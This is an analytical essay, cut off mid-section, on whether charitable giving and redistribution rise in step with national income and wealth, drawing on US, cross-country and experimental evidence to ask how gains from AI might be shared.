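# Do giving and redistribution keep pace with rising wealth? The historical record and what it implies for gains from AI

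## What it means for generosity to keep pace with wealth

People share what they have by giving to charity, and governments share it through taxes, public benefits and aid to poorer countries. These sums usually grow as a country gets richer, but whether they grow as fast as its wealth depends a good deal on what one measures.

Artificial intelligence (AI) adds some urgency to the question because it could greatly raise total output while changing who receives it. The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, has already fallen from about 61% worldwide in 1980 to 53% in 2025, according to the World Inequality Report's *Regional Wealth Inequality* chapter (2026). The rest of income went to the owners of land, buildings, companies and other capital. If AI takes over much paid work, the labour share could fall much further, and people who own little would then depend more on what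 owners choose to give and what governments collect.

### Income, wealth and the giving ratio

National income is what a country's residents earn in a year. It equals gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces within its borders, minus the wear and tear on buildings and machines, plus what residents earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. GDP alone is a usable approximation.

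National wealth is the value, at one moment, of everything a country's residents and government own, minus their debts. *Capital is Back* (Piketty and Zucman 2013) counts land, houses, machines, shares, bonds and private pension funds, mostly at market prices. It leaves out cars, furniture and the right to a future state pension. Because companies are valued at what investors will pay for their shares, an AI firm's founders become wealthier on the day investors decide it will earn enormous profits in the 2030s, even if the founders' income has not changed. Charitable foundations count as private wealth too, because the line between a rich family and its foundation is hard to draw. A billionaire who moves shares into a family foundation therefore does not change the country's measured private wealth.

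The giving ratio is charitable giving divided by income. A household that earns $50,000 and gives $1,000 has a giving ratio of 2%. Giving can also be measured against wealth. If the same household has $250,000 in wealth, its ratio is 0.4%.

### How giving responds when income rises

Economists describe the link between income and giving with a single number, the income elasticity of giving:

income elasticity of giving = percentage change in giving ÷ percentage change in income

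Benjamin Priday's *Are Rich People Really Less Generous?* (Econofact, 2020) summarises estimates that he and Jonathan Meer made from a survey of American households. A household whose income rises by about 17%, from $60,000 to $70,000, gives about 26% more. Dividing 26 by 17 gives an elasticity of about 1.5.

An elasticity of exactly 1 means that giving grows at the same rate as income, so the giving ratio stays constant. Above 1 the ratio rises with income, and below 1 it falls. If a country with an income of 100 gives away 2 and its income then doubles, the simple division gives only a rough answer because the change is so large. Economists instead compound the change by multiplying the original giving by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity.

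| Elasticity | Giving when income is 100 | Giving when income is 200 | Giving ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.48 | 1.74% |
| 1 | 2 | 4.00 | 2.00% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 4.92 | 2.46% |

The amount given grows in every row, even where the ratio drops. The gaps between the rows are modest after one doubling of income, but they widen with further growth. If income grew tenfold, an elasticity of 0.8 would lower the ratio to 1.26%, and an elasticity of 1.3 would raise it to almost 4%.

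Most estimates of the income elasticity of giving come from comparing households, and they can mislead when applied to a whole country. *Voluntary Giving and Economic Growth* (Heinemann, 2010) cites a review of 24 studies, nearly all of them about individual donors in the United States and Canada, with an average elasticity of 0.61. Heinemann's own long-run estimate for total American giving between 1968 and 2008 was about 1.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. After the doubling described above, the giving ratio would be about 1.5% with the first elasticity and 2.2% with the second. Part of the gap between the estimates may arise because growth moves people between income classes, which household studies hold fixed. Heinemann also suggests that donors copy one another, so that one person's larger gift prompts a neighbour's. The data are consistent with that, but some forty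 annual observations can't establish it.

A rising giving ratio doesn't prove that the elasticity is above 1 either. American individuals gave about 1.3% of personal income in 1929 and 1.8% in 1981, but Clotfelter (1985), in *Contributions by Individuals*, warned against reading an elasticity off that rise. The price of giving also changed over the period. In the United States, donors who itemise their deductions can subtract gifts from taxable income, so someone in a 39.6% tax bracket gives up only about 60 cents for each dollar that reaches the charity (Bakija, *Tax Policy and Philanthropy*). When tax rates rise, giving gets cheaper for these donors, and they may give more for that reason alone.

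### Dividing by income or by wealth

All of this measures generosity against income. Wealth would have been a more demanding standard over the past half-century, because it grew faster than income. Piketty and Zucman found that private wealth in eight large rich economies rose from two or three years' worth of national income in 1970 to between four and six years' in 2010. Using the newer World Inequality Database, which covers the whole world, Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025* that total wealth rose from about 390% of a year's income in 1980 to over 625% in 2025.

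If people had given away a steady 2% of world income throughout, their giving would have fallen from 0.51% to 0.32% of wealth, a drop of more than a third. Generosity would have kept pace with income but fallen well behind wealth.

Part of the reason wealth pulls ahead is slow growth. If a country saves 10% of its income each year and its income grows by 2%, wealth settles at five times income, because that is the only level at which a year's saving adds exactly 2% to the stock. Let growth slow to 1.5% and wealth drifts up towards nearly seven times income. Piketty and Zucman write this as β = s/g, where β is the ratio of wealth to income, s the saving rate and g the growth rate. (By the same arithmetic, a lasting burst of growth from AI would pull the ratio down, unless people saved more or asset prices kept climbing.)

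Bauluz and colleagues attribute the other part, roughly half of the rise since 1980, to higher prices for houses, shares and other assets. Prices can fall again, which is a reason for some caution when measuring giving as a share of wealth. American private wealth dropped from almost 500% of national income in 2007 to about 400% in 2010. If Americans had given a constant 2% of income over those years, their giving would have risen from 0.4% to 0.5% of wealth without any increase in generosity.

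Measuring households' giving as a share of their income can be misleading. In the survey that Priday and Meer used, the group with the lowest incomes, up to $11,200 a year, appeared to give away more than 33% of its income on average, against 1.84% for everyone else. That group included both poor people and well-off retirees who had little income and gave from their savings. Once Priday and Meer adjusted for such outliers, the average share was fairly flat, between 1.44% and 2.01% across income groups. They also estimated that a household whose wealth rises by a third, from $150,000 to $200,000, gives 9.8% more, an elasticity of about 0.3. The same households' giving increases more than proportionally when their pay rises, but much less than proportionally when their assets grow.

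Even a clean chart of the share of income given at each income level doesn't establish how giving changes as people get richer. The chart compares rich people with poor people, who differ in age, religion and much else besides income. *What is the Real Relationship between Income and Charitable Giving?* (McClelland and Brooks, 2004) showed that such "giving curves" and income elasticities measure different things.

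Income is a sensible base for measuring most wage earners' giving, since they give from it. But it can be nearly useless for the founder of a valuable company, who may draw a small salary, sell few shares and gain billions on paper. Nearly all the growth in wealth relative to income has also been private. According to the World Inequality Report, private wealth rose from about 350% to over 500% of world income between 1995 and 2025, while public wealth stayed at around 80–90%.

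### Amount, share, sacrifice and need

People who argue about whether the rich are generous often apply different standards without noticing. The crudest standard is the total amount given. Giving to US charities passed $600 billion for the first time in 2025, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Such totals rise with prices and population as well as with generosity. Heinemann points out that they also include some double counting, because a gift to a foundation counts once when the donor makes it and again when the foundation passes the money on.

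Measuring giving as a share of income adjusts for differences in income. It also treats $400 from a household with a $20,000 income as equal to $40,000 from one with a $2 million income, because both gave 2%. Many people would object that only the poorer household has gone without something.

That objection appeals to sacrifice, meaning how much worse off the gift leaves the giver. National accounts don't record this, and estimating it requires a view about how much an extra dollar is worth to people at different incomes. If that worth halves each time income doubles, everyone who gives 2% of their income makes the same sacrifice, and the share of income given is a fair guide. If it falls faster, the rich have to give a larger share to sacrifice as much. Tax relief complicates the estimate, since the donor in Bakija's example bears only about 60% of the cost of the gift and the treasury forgoes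 the rest.

Generosity can also be measured by how much of the need has been met, regardless of the giver. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, used household surveys from 23 countries that are home to half the world's poor. They estimated that cutting the poverty rate there from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. That is 5.5 times the resulting reduction in the poverty gap (the total shortfall of poor people's spending below the poverty line), because real programmes have limited information about who is poor. The worldwide cost would be roughly 0.3% of global GDP, or about $318 billion a year according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business account of the work. About 800 million people were still living in extreme poverty in 2025, according to Karlan, Blumenstock and Youssoufou (2026), in *End of extreme poverty*.

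A need of this kind can shrink as a share of global income. If global income doubled and the cost stayed the same, 0.15% would cover it, and donors could do more good while giving a smaller share. Giving can also be large in total without reducing the need. Americans already give nearly twice $318 billion a year, but to charities of every kind, and religion receives the largest share at both the lowest and the highest incomes that Priday and Meer studied.

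In the earlier example, the country with an elasticity of 0.8 gives 74% more after its income doubles, so its generosity has grown if we measure it by amount. But the share of income it gives has fallen from 2% to 1.74%. The sacrifice has very probably fallen too, because people now keep 196.5 for every 100 of original income, up from 98. If the need is fixed, they are meeting more of it than before. Anyone who says that this country's generosity has or hasn't kept pace has to specify which measure they mean.

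### Gifts, taxes and the rules that shape pay

Charitable giving and tax revenue respond differently to growth because donors choose whether to give, how much and to whom, while individual taxpayers don't have those choices. Under a progressive income tax, rising incomes push people into higher brackets, so revenue grows faster than income unless lawmakers adjust the brackets. Heinemann cites an OECD estimate that US income-tax revenue changes by 1.3% for each 1% change in GDP over the business cycle. Charitable giving has no rate schedule that raises it automatically as incomes grow.

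But a government can collect more tax without redistributing more, if it spends the money on people who are already comfortable. Redistribution is the change that taxes and public benefits make to how income or wealth is spread. *Predistribution vs. Redistribution* (Bozio, Garbinti and colleagues, 2023) measures it as the percentage by which inequality falls between pretax and post-tax income. In France in 2010–2018, the average income of the top 10% was 8.0 times that of the bottom half before tax and 3.9 times after it, a reduction of 51%. In the United States the ratio was 15.7 before tax and 8.4 after it, a reduction of 47%. The paper counts public services as income and credits people with equal lump sums for health care and schooling. That is a generous assumption about how far those services reach the poor, but the paper reports that other assumptions leave its conclusions unchanged.

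The two governments redistribute to a similar degree, but the United States still ends up more than twice as unequal on this ratio because the difference already exists in incomes before tax. Minimum wages, union power, company law and access to education all affect those incomes, and political scientists call such policies predistribution. Bozio and colleagues can't say how much of the French–American gap these policies explain, because nobody can observe what incomes would have been without them.

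Predistribution can also make a government appear to redistribute less by the usual measure, the percentage by which redistribution reduces inequality. If a high earner makes 100 and a low earner makes 10, and the government pays each of them 10 from newly discovered oil, the ratio between their incomes falls from 10 to 5.5, a reduction of 45%. If a higher minimum wage had already raised the low earner's income to 20, the same payment would lower the ratio from 5 to about 3.7, a reduction of only 27%, even though incomes would end up more equal than in the first case.

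By contrast, redistribution in the United States has clearly increased since the 1970s, but the gap after tax has still widened. In 1975 taxes and public spending cut the ratio between the top tenth and the bottom half from about 8 to about 5, much as in France. By 2015 they cut it by around half, but the pretax ratio had doubled to 16. That left a post-tax ratio of 8, about the same as the pretax ratio in 1975.

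## How private giving changes as people and countries get richer

The United States has the longest national record of private giving, and donations there have grown at about the same pace as the economy for half a century. Giving USA's total of $617.2 billion for 2025 was 2.0% of that year's GDP of $30,762 billion, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). Some press articles have put the ratio at 2.5%, but that would require about $769 billion in donations.

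### Half a century at 2% of GDP

Americans gave 2.1% of GDP to charity in 1971, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Stubborn 2% Giving Rate* (2013). The ratio was below 2% for much of the 1970s and 1980s, then climbed to 2.3% in 2000. Foundation Source (2026), a company that serves private foundations, found in Giving USA's forty-year series that the ratio slipped to 1.9% from 2009 to 2011, after the financial crisis, and has been at or above 2% every year since 2012, peaking at 2.3% in 2021.

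Small changes in this ratio don't mean much, because Giving USA estimates the totals partly from economic indicators and revises them for years as tax data come in. *Giving USA 2022* first estimated 2021 giving at nearly $485 billion (Collins and Flannery 2022), or 2.0% of GDP. The current figure for 2021 is 2.3%, which implies about $545 billion, so revisions must have added about $60 billion. The 2025 figure could change too.

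The long-run flatness of giving as a share of GDP is harder to dismiss. US giving per person rose three-and-a-half-fold after inflation between 1954 and 2016, while giving as a share of GDP rose only very slightly, according to *Statistics on U.S. Generosity*, a collection of figures from the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors. Income per person must therefore have at least roughly tripled. With a tripling of income, an income elasticity of 1.3 would have raised a 2% giving share to 2.8%, and an elasticity of 0.8 would have cut it to 1.6%. Neither change happened, which fits Heinemann's long-run elasticity estimate of close to 1.

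In the late 1980s and early 1990s Independent Sector, a coalition of charities and foundations, ran magazine, radio and television advertisements urging Americans to give 5% of their income, when its surveys put the average at about 2%. The campaign had millions of dollars from foundations and free help from advertising agencies. John Thomas, its vice president for communications at the time, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that there were a few blips but never a strong, measurable increase in giving.

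Nobody has a very good explanation for why the ratio is near 2% rather than 1% or 4%. The economist John List attributes nearly 40% of its year-to-year variation to the previous year's change in share prices, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2017). But giving moves much less than the stock market. In 2025 the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 13.4% after inflation and giving rose 3.0%.

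### Fewer donors and larger fortunes

Although total giving has been steady, the share from living individuals fell from 80% in 1986–1990 to 64% in 2025, according to Uchida (2026), in *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends*. Their giving peaked at 2.4% of disposable income (what households have left after tax) in 2000 and again in 2005. By 2023 it had fallen to 1.7%, and it has barely changed since. Wruck (2026), in *Has the “Great Wealth Transfer” Finally Begun?*, fitted trend lines to forty years of these figures and found that total giving rose slowly as a share of GDP, while individual giving was flat or slightly declining as a share of disposable income.

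Using the same statistics, the charity monitor Give.org concludes in *As America Nears 250, Giving USA 2026 Highlights Changing Giving Trends* (2026) that giving has not kept pace with the economy. That fairly describes giving by individuals since 2005, but not total giving, which grew by 5.7% in 2025 while GDP grew by 5.0%, both before adjusting for inflation.

Foundations make up much of the difference, since their share of giving rose from 7% in the late 1980s to 18% in the past five years. But their grants come from money that donors gave away earlier. American law requires private foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, so their grants tend to rise with share prices even without new gifts. Excluding foundation grants, American giving in 2025 comes to 1.6% of GDP. Excluding them would lower the late-1980s figures far less, so part of the apparent stability since then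 comes from earlier gifts and the investment returns on them.

Bequests, the gifts people leave in their wills, have also grown, though erratically. They reached $62.2 billion in 2025, which was 10% of all giving and 16.6% more than in 2024 after inflation. Jon Bergdoll, Giving USA's lead analyst, points out in Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) that $3.1 billion of this came from the estate of the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. That equals about 30% of the year's increase. Bequests had fallen sharply in 2024, and even after the rebound they were 13.3% below their 2023 level. Over four decades they have stayed between 7% and 10% of giving, and the past five years are at the top of that range. Bergdoll thinks one cause may be that a wealthy generation is ageing, but the rise may simply follow from several good years for shares.

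Companies gave $43.7 billion in 2025, a record 7% of all giving. Corporate giving has grown faster than other kinds in recent years, but it has fallen as a share of pre-tax profits, from 2% in 1986 to about 1% in 2025.

The share of American households that gave to charity fell from 66.2% in 2000 to 49.6% in 2018, according to the Indiana University Lilly Family School of Philanthropy's *The Giving Environment*. The share giving to religious causes fell by 17.5 percentage points and the share giving to secular causes by 13.6, so falling church attendance can't fully explain the decline. Total giving held up because the remaining donors gave more, and probably because many of those who stopped had never given much.

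Some of the people who stopped giving were not poor. In a Give.org survey, 59% of former donors with household incomes above $70,000 agreed that people with significantly more money should give instead of them. If people judge their duty to give by comparing themselves with those who are richer, a growing number of visible fortunes could discourage comfortable middle-class people from giving.

Religious organisations' share of all donations has also fallen, from 58% in the five years from 1982 to 32% in 2012–2016 and 23% by 2025. Total giving in the early 1980s was a little under 2% of GDP, so religious giving must have been roughly 1% of GDP then, and it is about 0.5% now. Other giving rose from perhaps 0.8% of GDP to 1.5%. Americans have therefore given a growing share of national income to secular causes for forty years, but the decline in religious giving has hidden this increase in the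 total.

But not all of that growth has reached working charities. Collins and Flannery estimate that 30% of individual giving now goes into foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend grants later), up from 5% thirty years earlier.

### Poorer countries report giving a larger share

Comparisons between countries look less favourable to the rich than the American record. In early 2026 the Charities Aid Foundation (CAF), a British charity, surveyed 60,443 people in 105 countries about their giving during 2025. It surveyed 250 to 1,000 adults in most countries (Katanich 2026, *Europe's most charitable countries*). CAF counts gifts to charities and religious organisations, and money given directly to people in need other than family and friends. People gave away 1% of their income on average. Africans gave the most, at 1.6%, and Europeans the least, at 0.6%, according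 to CAF's *Donor Insights*.

Among 105 countries, Nigerians gave the largest share of their income, 2.8%, and the Japanese gave the smallest, 0.2%. Japan's GDP per person is about 28 times Nigeria's. If incomes differ by the same factor, the average Japanese person gives only about twice as much money as the average Nigerian.

The gap between broader groups of countries is smaller than the gap between those two extremes. The Charities Aid Foundation's *Donor Insights* (2025), which covers giving in 2024, sorts countries by income.

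| Country group | Average share of income given | Highest in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1.45% | Uganda, 2.04% |
| Lower-middle income | 1.43% | Nigeria, 2.83% |
| Upper-middle income | 1.02% | China, 2.19% |
| High income | 0.70% | Qatar and United Arab Emirates, 1.92% |

The share of income that people give roughly halves from the poorest group to the richest. If people in the richest group earn about fifty times as much, the elasticity is about 0.8, meaning that giving rises by about 0.8% for each 1% rise in income. But there are large exceptions. The share in China was about three times the high-income average, and it was nearly as high in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are among the richest countries in the world.

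Americans gave only 0.9% of their income in 2025 and ranked 47th in this survey, according to CAF America's *7 key takeaways about generosity in the U.S* (2026). But Philanthropy Roundtable, which compares donations with GDP, finds that Americans give about twice as much as Canadians and 3 to 15 times as much as people in other developed countries.

CAF's American figure is lower than Giving USA's, probably because the two measures treat rich donors differently. CAF averages people's percentages, so everyone counts equally, including those who gave nothing. Dividing Giving USA's total by GDP gives more weight to people with more money. Differences in what the measures include don't explain the gap, since CAF counts cash given to strangers and Giving USA doesn't, which should make CAF's figure higher.

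Suppose that nine people earn $50,000 each and give 1%, while a tenth earns $550,000 and gives 5%. The average of their percentages is 1.4%, but together they give $32,000 out of $1 million, or 3.2%. The 1.4% figure is a better guide to how typical people behave, and the 3.2% figure to how much money is given. The gap between them widens when income becomes concentrated among people who give large shares.

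Surveys and tax returns also miss different groups of donors. A survey of 1,000 adults will include hardly any multimillionaires, and it relies on people remembering what they gave. American tax returns capture large gifts but have recorded only gifts from taxpayers who itemise their deductions, which leaves out many poorer donors.

Researchers have also defined giving differently. In the mid-twentieth century, economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research counted both donations to institutions and gifts between people from different families. By this measure, private giving averaged 2.7% of national product between 1929 and 1959, and passed 3% in the late 1950s. CAF's survey still leaves out help to relatives and friends, which may be the main form of sharing in countries without state pensions. The gap between poor and rich countries could therefore be wider than it appears in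 CAF's figures.

### Religion, nearby need and crowding out

Religion may explain the gap. When Philanthropy Roundtable controls for income, education and other characteristics, Americans who attend services at least twice a month still give over four times as much as those who never attend. Mosun Layode, who heads the African Philanthropy Forum, writes in Charities Aid Foundation's *Nigeria* (2026) that religion there is a channel for giving and defines why people give. The Gulf states also fit this explanation, as they are very rich and very observant, and their people give well above the average for high-income countries.

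Religious donations can't account for the whole difference. People in the ten most generous countries gave 2.1% of their income, and 45% of that money went directly to people in need. These direct gifts alone, at more than 0.9% of income, exceed the share Europeans give in total. Faith may prompt direct gifts too. In CAF's earlier survey, 37% of people who gave for religious reasons gave only to causes that weren't overtly religious. But religion is a weaker explanation for China, a largely secular society where people reported giving 2.19% of their income.

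The prominence of direct gifts suggests a simpler explanation, that people in poor countries meet more people who need help. Layode observes that Nigerians tend to support individuals and causes they know, and are wary of institutions whose use of money is unclear. In a group of 19 countries where fewer than half of people feel a strong sense of belonging to their local community, people give 0.6% of their income on average. Ukraine is in this group, but Ukrainians gave 1.2% while their country was at war.

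CAF itself puts more weight on belonging. In the 24 countries where more than 80% of people feel a strong local attachment, residents give 1.7% of their income. But all 24 are in Africa or Asia, while 11 of the 19 countries with the weakest attachment are in Europe, so this comparison can't separate the effect of attachment from those of poverty, religion or a weak state. The same pattern appears within the United States, where people who feel more connected to their communities give 1.4% of their income and those who feel less connected give 0.5%, though generous people may also be more likely to join community groups.

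If nearby need drives giving, a falling ratio is partly good news, because people are giving less as fewer of their neighbours are destitute. But they may not redirect the money to poorer people further away. Norway and Sweden were the only countries in the 2026 survey where more than half of donors supported charities that work internationally.

Another explanation is that people in rich countries already pay for hospitals, pensions and income support through their taxes, and may see less reason to give. Economists call this crowding out. In the purest case, a donor cares only about how much money a homeless shelter receives. If the government taxes her $100 and passes it to the shelter, she cuts her own gift by $100 and the shelter gains nothing. Most donors also get some satisfaction from giving itself, which economists call warm glow, so they cut their gifts by less than $100.

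Estimates of how government support affects private giving vary widely. In *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (2017), Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers pooled the existing research and found that about two-thirds of the estimates were negative and one-third positive. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced private giving by 64 cents on average. In nonexperimental data, it was associated with a six-cent increase. One likely reason for the difference is that participants in an experiment see exactly what the "government" contributes, whereas few donors know what grants a charity receives.

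Even where government grants crowd out much private giving, donors may not be reacting to taxes at all. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, followed more than 8,000 American charities and found that a dollar of government grant reduced private donations by about 75 cents. Nearly all of the drop occurred because the charities cut back their fundraising once they had the grant.

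These studies concern grants to particular charities. The American New Deal of the 1930s is closer to the growth of a whole welfare state. In *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd-Out during the Great Depression*, Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman (2007) matched the charitable spending of six Christian denominations with local New Deal spending. To isolate the effect of government relief, they used differences in relief that arose from the political strength of each state's delegation in Congress rather than from the state's level of hardship. Church charity fell by about 30% in response to the New Deal, but this was only about three cents for each dollar the government spent, because the government's programmes were much larger than the churches'.

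Rich countries now commonly spend around a fifth of GDP on social programmes. If each dollar of that spending displaced three cents of donations, the total displaced would be 0.6% of GDP, not far from the gap of 0.75 percentage points between low- and high-income countries in CAF's survey. This calculation is very rough, since it applies an estimate for American churches in the Depression to the whole modern world, but it suggests that even weak crowding out could account for a good part of the gap. At 64 or 75 cents, the same calculation would absurdly imply that governments displace donations worth 13–15% of GDP.

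The American record since the 1970s is some evidence against the theory that government redistribution crowds out private giving, because redistribution increased while the giving ratio stayed near 2%. Rising incomes at the top may have hidden some crowding out by increasing the number of people who make very large gifts.

Religion clearly affects who gives, but it seems the weakest of the three explanations of the whole gap. The other two, nearby need and crowding out, are hard to tell apart because governments in rich countries remove much of the need that people would otherwise see. If either largely explains the gap, the lower giving ratio in rich countries doesn't by itself show that wealth makes people less generous.

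### What households do when their income rises

Comparing households within one country removes most differences in government and culture. Meer and Priday used interviews with the same 10,665 American households every other year from 2000 to 2016, and found that the share of income given was fairly flat across income groups.

Many earlier researchers found a U-shaped curve, in which the poorest and the richest give larger shares of their income than the middle. Nonprofit Quarterly still treated it as an established fact in 2017. Outliers can produce the left-hand side of the U. Suppose ten households each have an income of $10,000. Nine are poor and give $100 each, or 1%. The tenth is a retired couple with $1 million in savings who give $8,000, or 80% of their income. That couple raises the group's average from 1% to 8.9%.

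Tax records can create the same curve in another way. Low-income households have little reason to itemise their deductions unless they have given a great deal, so the low-income donors who appear in the records are unusually generous or are living off savings. A minority of poor households do give large shares of what they have, often because they tithe, and an average makes them look typical.

The right-hand side of the U, where the share of income given rises among the richest households, may be more real than the left. Meer and Priday's survey contains only two observations of households earning more than $2 million, so Priday's Econofact article uses tables from the American tax authority. Households with incomes between $2 million and $5 million gave 3.44% of their income on average. Those with $10 million or more gave about 8.6%, an average of $2.6 million each. Priday warns against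 generalising from these less detailed data. The figures may be distorted because people often make a large gift in the year they sell a company, when the deduction is most valuable to them.

Meer and Priday also followed each household as its income changed, to separate the effect of money from other differences between rich and poor people. The elasticity of about 1.5 comes from these estimates. At that elasticity, a household that earns $60,000 and gives $1,200, or 2% of its income, would give about $1,510, or 2.2%, after a raise to $70,000. The same raise also makes a household 2.2 percentage points more likely to give at all.

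This is the strongest evidence that people become more generous as they get richer, but it doesn't fit the national record. If the same elasticity had held while American income per person tripled since the 1950s, the giving ratio would have risen from 2% to about 3.5%. Other changes that reduced giving, such as the decline of religion, may explain some of the difference.

Giving may also depend on whether everyone else is getting richer at the same time. A raise moves a household up relative to its neighbours, but when a whole country grows, the typical household keeps its place in the ranking. If people give according to how well off they feel compared with others, a raise would increase the share they give and national growth wouldn't. No study here tests this directly, but people's explanations are consistent with it. In high-income countries, 44% of those who gave nothing told CAF that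 they couldn't afford to, against 37% elsewhere. In the United States the figure was 66%, and the feeling persisted even among affluent households.

### Experiments on class and windfalls

Psychologists have studied whether higher social rank makes people less generous. The best-known work is *Having Less, Giving More* (2010), by Paul Piff, Michael Kraus and colleagues. In the first of their four studies, 115 people each decided how many of ten points to share with an anonymous partner, and those who placed themselves lower on a ladder of social rank gave more. In the second, the researchers asked some participants to compare themselves with people at the very top of society and others with people at the very bottom. Those made to feel lower in rank said that people should give a larger share of their income to charity. In the other two studies, lower-class participants were more trusting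 and more helpful.

Studies with larger samples have found the opposite pattern. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) reports eight studies based on large representative surveys, including German, American and international ones. In samples of between 3,957 and 32,090 people, higher-class people were more likely to donate and gave a higher percentage of their family income. They were also more likely to volunteer, and in an economic game with 1,421 participants they were more trusting and more trustworthy towards a stranger. The effects varied between countries and measures, but none of the studies found the negative effect expected from Piff's results.

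The large surveys deserve more weight as evidence of how rich and poor people actually behave, although respondents may exaggerate their good deeds. Both lines of research are limited as evidence about national growth, because class is relative and growth can make everyone richer without raising everyone's class.

Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop avoided self-reports in *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor, or Do They Just Have More Money?* (2017). They delivered misaddressed envelopes to rich and poor households in a Dutch city to see who would send them on. Each envelope held either €5 or €20, which was visible from the outside. Some contained cash, and others contained a bank transfer card that only the intended recipient could use, so keeping the card brought no gain.

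The rich households returned the envelopes far more often, but the researchers thought this might have little to do with character. Twenty euros in cash is more tempting to someone short of money, and a person with pressing bills may not get round to an errand for a stranger. Once the researchers adjusted for the value of the money and the strains of poverty, the difference in underlying preferences disappeared. Growth that relieves financial pressure could therefore lead people to act more generously without changing how much they care about others. The experiment doesn't show how far this would go once most people are comfortable, or whether someone who returns a letter would also give up 2% of a salary.

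*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023), by Ryan Dwyer, William Brady, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, tested generosity with larger sums. Two wealthy donors funded gifts of $10,000 to each of 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, with almost no conditions. On average, recipients spent more than $6,400 in ways that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity. The researchers had asked half of them to share their spending decisions on Twitter and the other half to keep them private. Both halves were about equally generous, so a wish to look good probably wasn't the main motive.

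Charities received about 17% of the windfall, many times the share of ordinary income that people give in any of the seven countries. Much of the other spending on people probably went to family and friends, which neither CAF nor Giving USA would count as giving. The recipients had also just benefited from a stranger's generosity, which may have made them more generous, and they had not already committed the money to expenses such as a mortgage or school fees, as people soon do with a monthly pay rise. The result is better evidence about one-off payments than about the slow growth of national income, during which Americans have continued to give about 2%.

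## Would far greater wealth lead people to give a larger share?

The argument for expecting a rising share is that people can satisfy their own strongest wants before the world runs out of people who need help. The first $10,000 a year keeps someone fed and housed, while the hundredth pays for better hotels. But the hundredth $10,000 given to a large, poor population does nearly as much good as the first. As they get richer, anyone who cares even slightly about others should therefore reach a point where they would rather give the next dollar away than spend it on themselves.

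### A model of the choice

Let c be what a person spends on themselves in a year and g what they give away. Suppose one more dollar of their own consumption is worth c^(-η) to them, and one more dollar of giving is worth α·g^(-γ). The exponents η and γ determine how quickly these values fall as each kind of spending rises. For example, if η = 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of the next dollar consumed to a quarter, and if γ = 1, doubling giving halves the value of the next dollar given. The number α describes how much the person cares about giving.

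The person does best by shifting money between the two until the last dollar is worth the same in either use:

c^(-η) = α·g^(-γ), so g = α^(1/γ)·c^(η/γ)

If η is larger than γ, giving grows faster than consumption, and the share given rises with wealth. The share stays fixed if the exponents are equal and falls if γ is larger.

If η = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.002, and money is counted in units of $10,000, giving is 0.002·c². Someone who consumes $100,000 a year (c = 10) gives 0.2 units, or $2,000, which is about 2% of consumption and giving combined. At $1 million of consumption, the person gives $200,000, or 17% of the total. At $10 million, the person gives $20 million, or 67%. The share rises even though the person cares no more about others, since α is constant.

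The result depends heavily on the ratio of the two exponents. The table starts everyone at 2%.

| Own consumption | Share given if η/γ = 1 | If η/γ = 1.5 | If η/γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| $1 million | 2% | 6% | 17% |
| $10 million | 2% | 17% | 67% |

In the limiting case where γ is zero, the good done by giving has no diminishing returns. Each dollar given is worth α, so the person consumes up to the point where c^(-η) = α and gives away everything above it. With the same η and α, that threshold is about $224,000 a year. Someone with $200,000 gives nothing, and someone with $30 million gives more than 99%.

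Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss this case in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-run future. In a footnote, they write a person's satisfaction as f(x) + y, where x is self-interested spending, y is altruistic spending, and only x has diminishing returns.

There is decent reason to think γ might be close to zero for someone who cares only about results, because one donor's gift is tiny beside the need. *More on Altruism*, by the economist David Friedman, retells a test of this idea by the social scientist Howard Margolis. In it, a donor who earns $100,000 and gives $10,000 of it to the Red Cross gets a $10,000 raise. If the Red Cross serves ten thousand people, another $1,000 comes to ten cents each, which hardly changes how much they need the next ten cents. So the donor should keep giving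 until nearly the whole raise is gone. Likewise, a pay cut should come almost entirely out of the gift.

Real donors don't do this. In the American household estimates described earlier, a $10,000 raise increased a typical gift by about $310. Friedman concludes that concern for recipients' welfare can't fully explain what people call altruism.

### Why the ratio has stayed flat

The worked example also fits the historical record poorly. If a country of people like the one in the example began by giving 2% of its income and that income tripled, it would then give about 5.5%, but the American share stayed near 2% when income tripled. Even American households with incomes above $10 million, who average about $30 million, give only around 8.6% of their income, rather than the 67% the example implies. An exponent ratio of about 1.3 would fit these households.

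Part of the shortfall comes from saving, which the model leaves out. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return, but they probably reinvest most of that return. Their giving is perhaps 20–50% of what they spend, though nobody measures billionaires' consumption well. Measured against spending, their giving looks much closer to what the model predicts. Whether it fits the model depends on what they eventually do with their savings.

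Another candidate is warm glow. James Andreoni, who gave the idea its standard form in economics around 1990, assumed that donors value their own contribution as well as what the charity achieves. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* treats warm glow as a private good, because only the contributor enjoys it. Like other private pleasures, it can diminish as a donor gives more. If a gift of $1,000 brings most of the glow of a gift of $10,000, γ is high however much need remains, and if γ is as high as η, the share given never rises.

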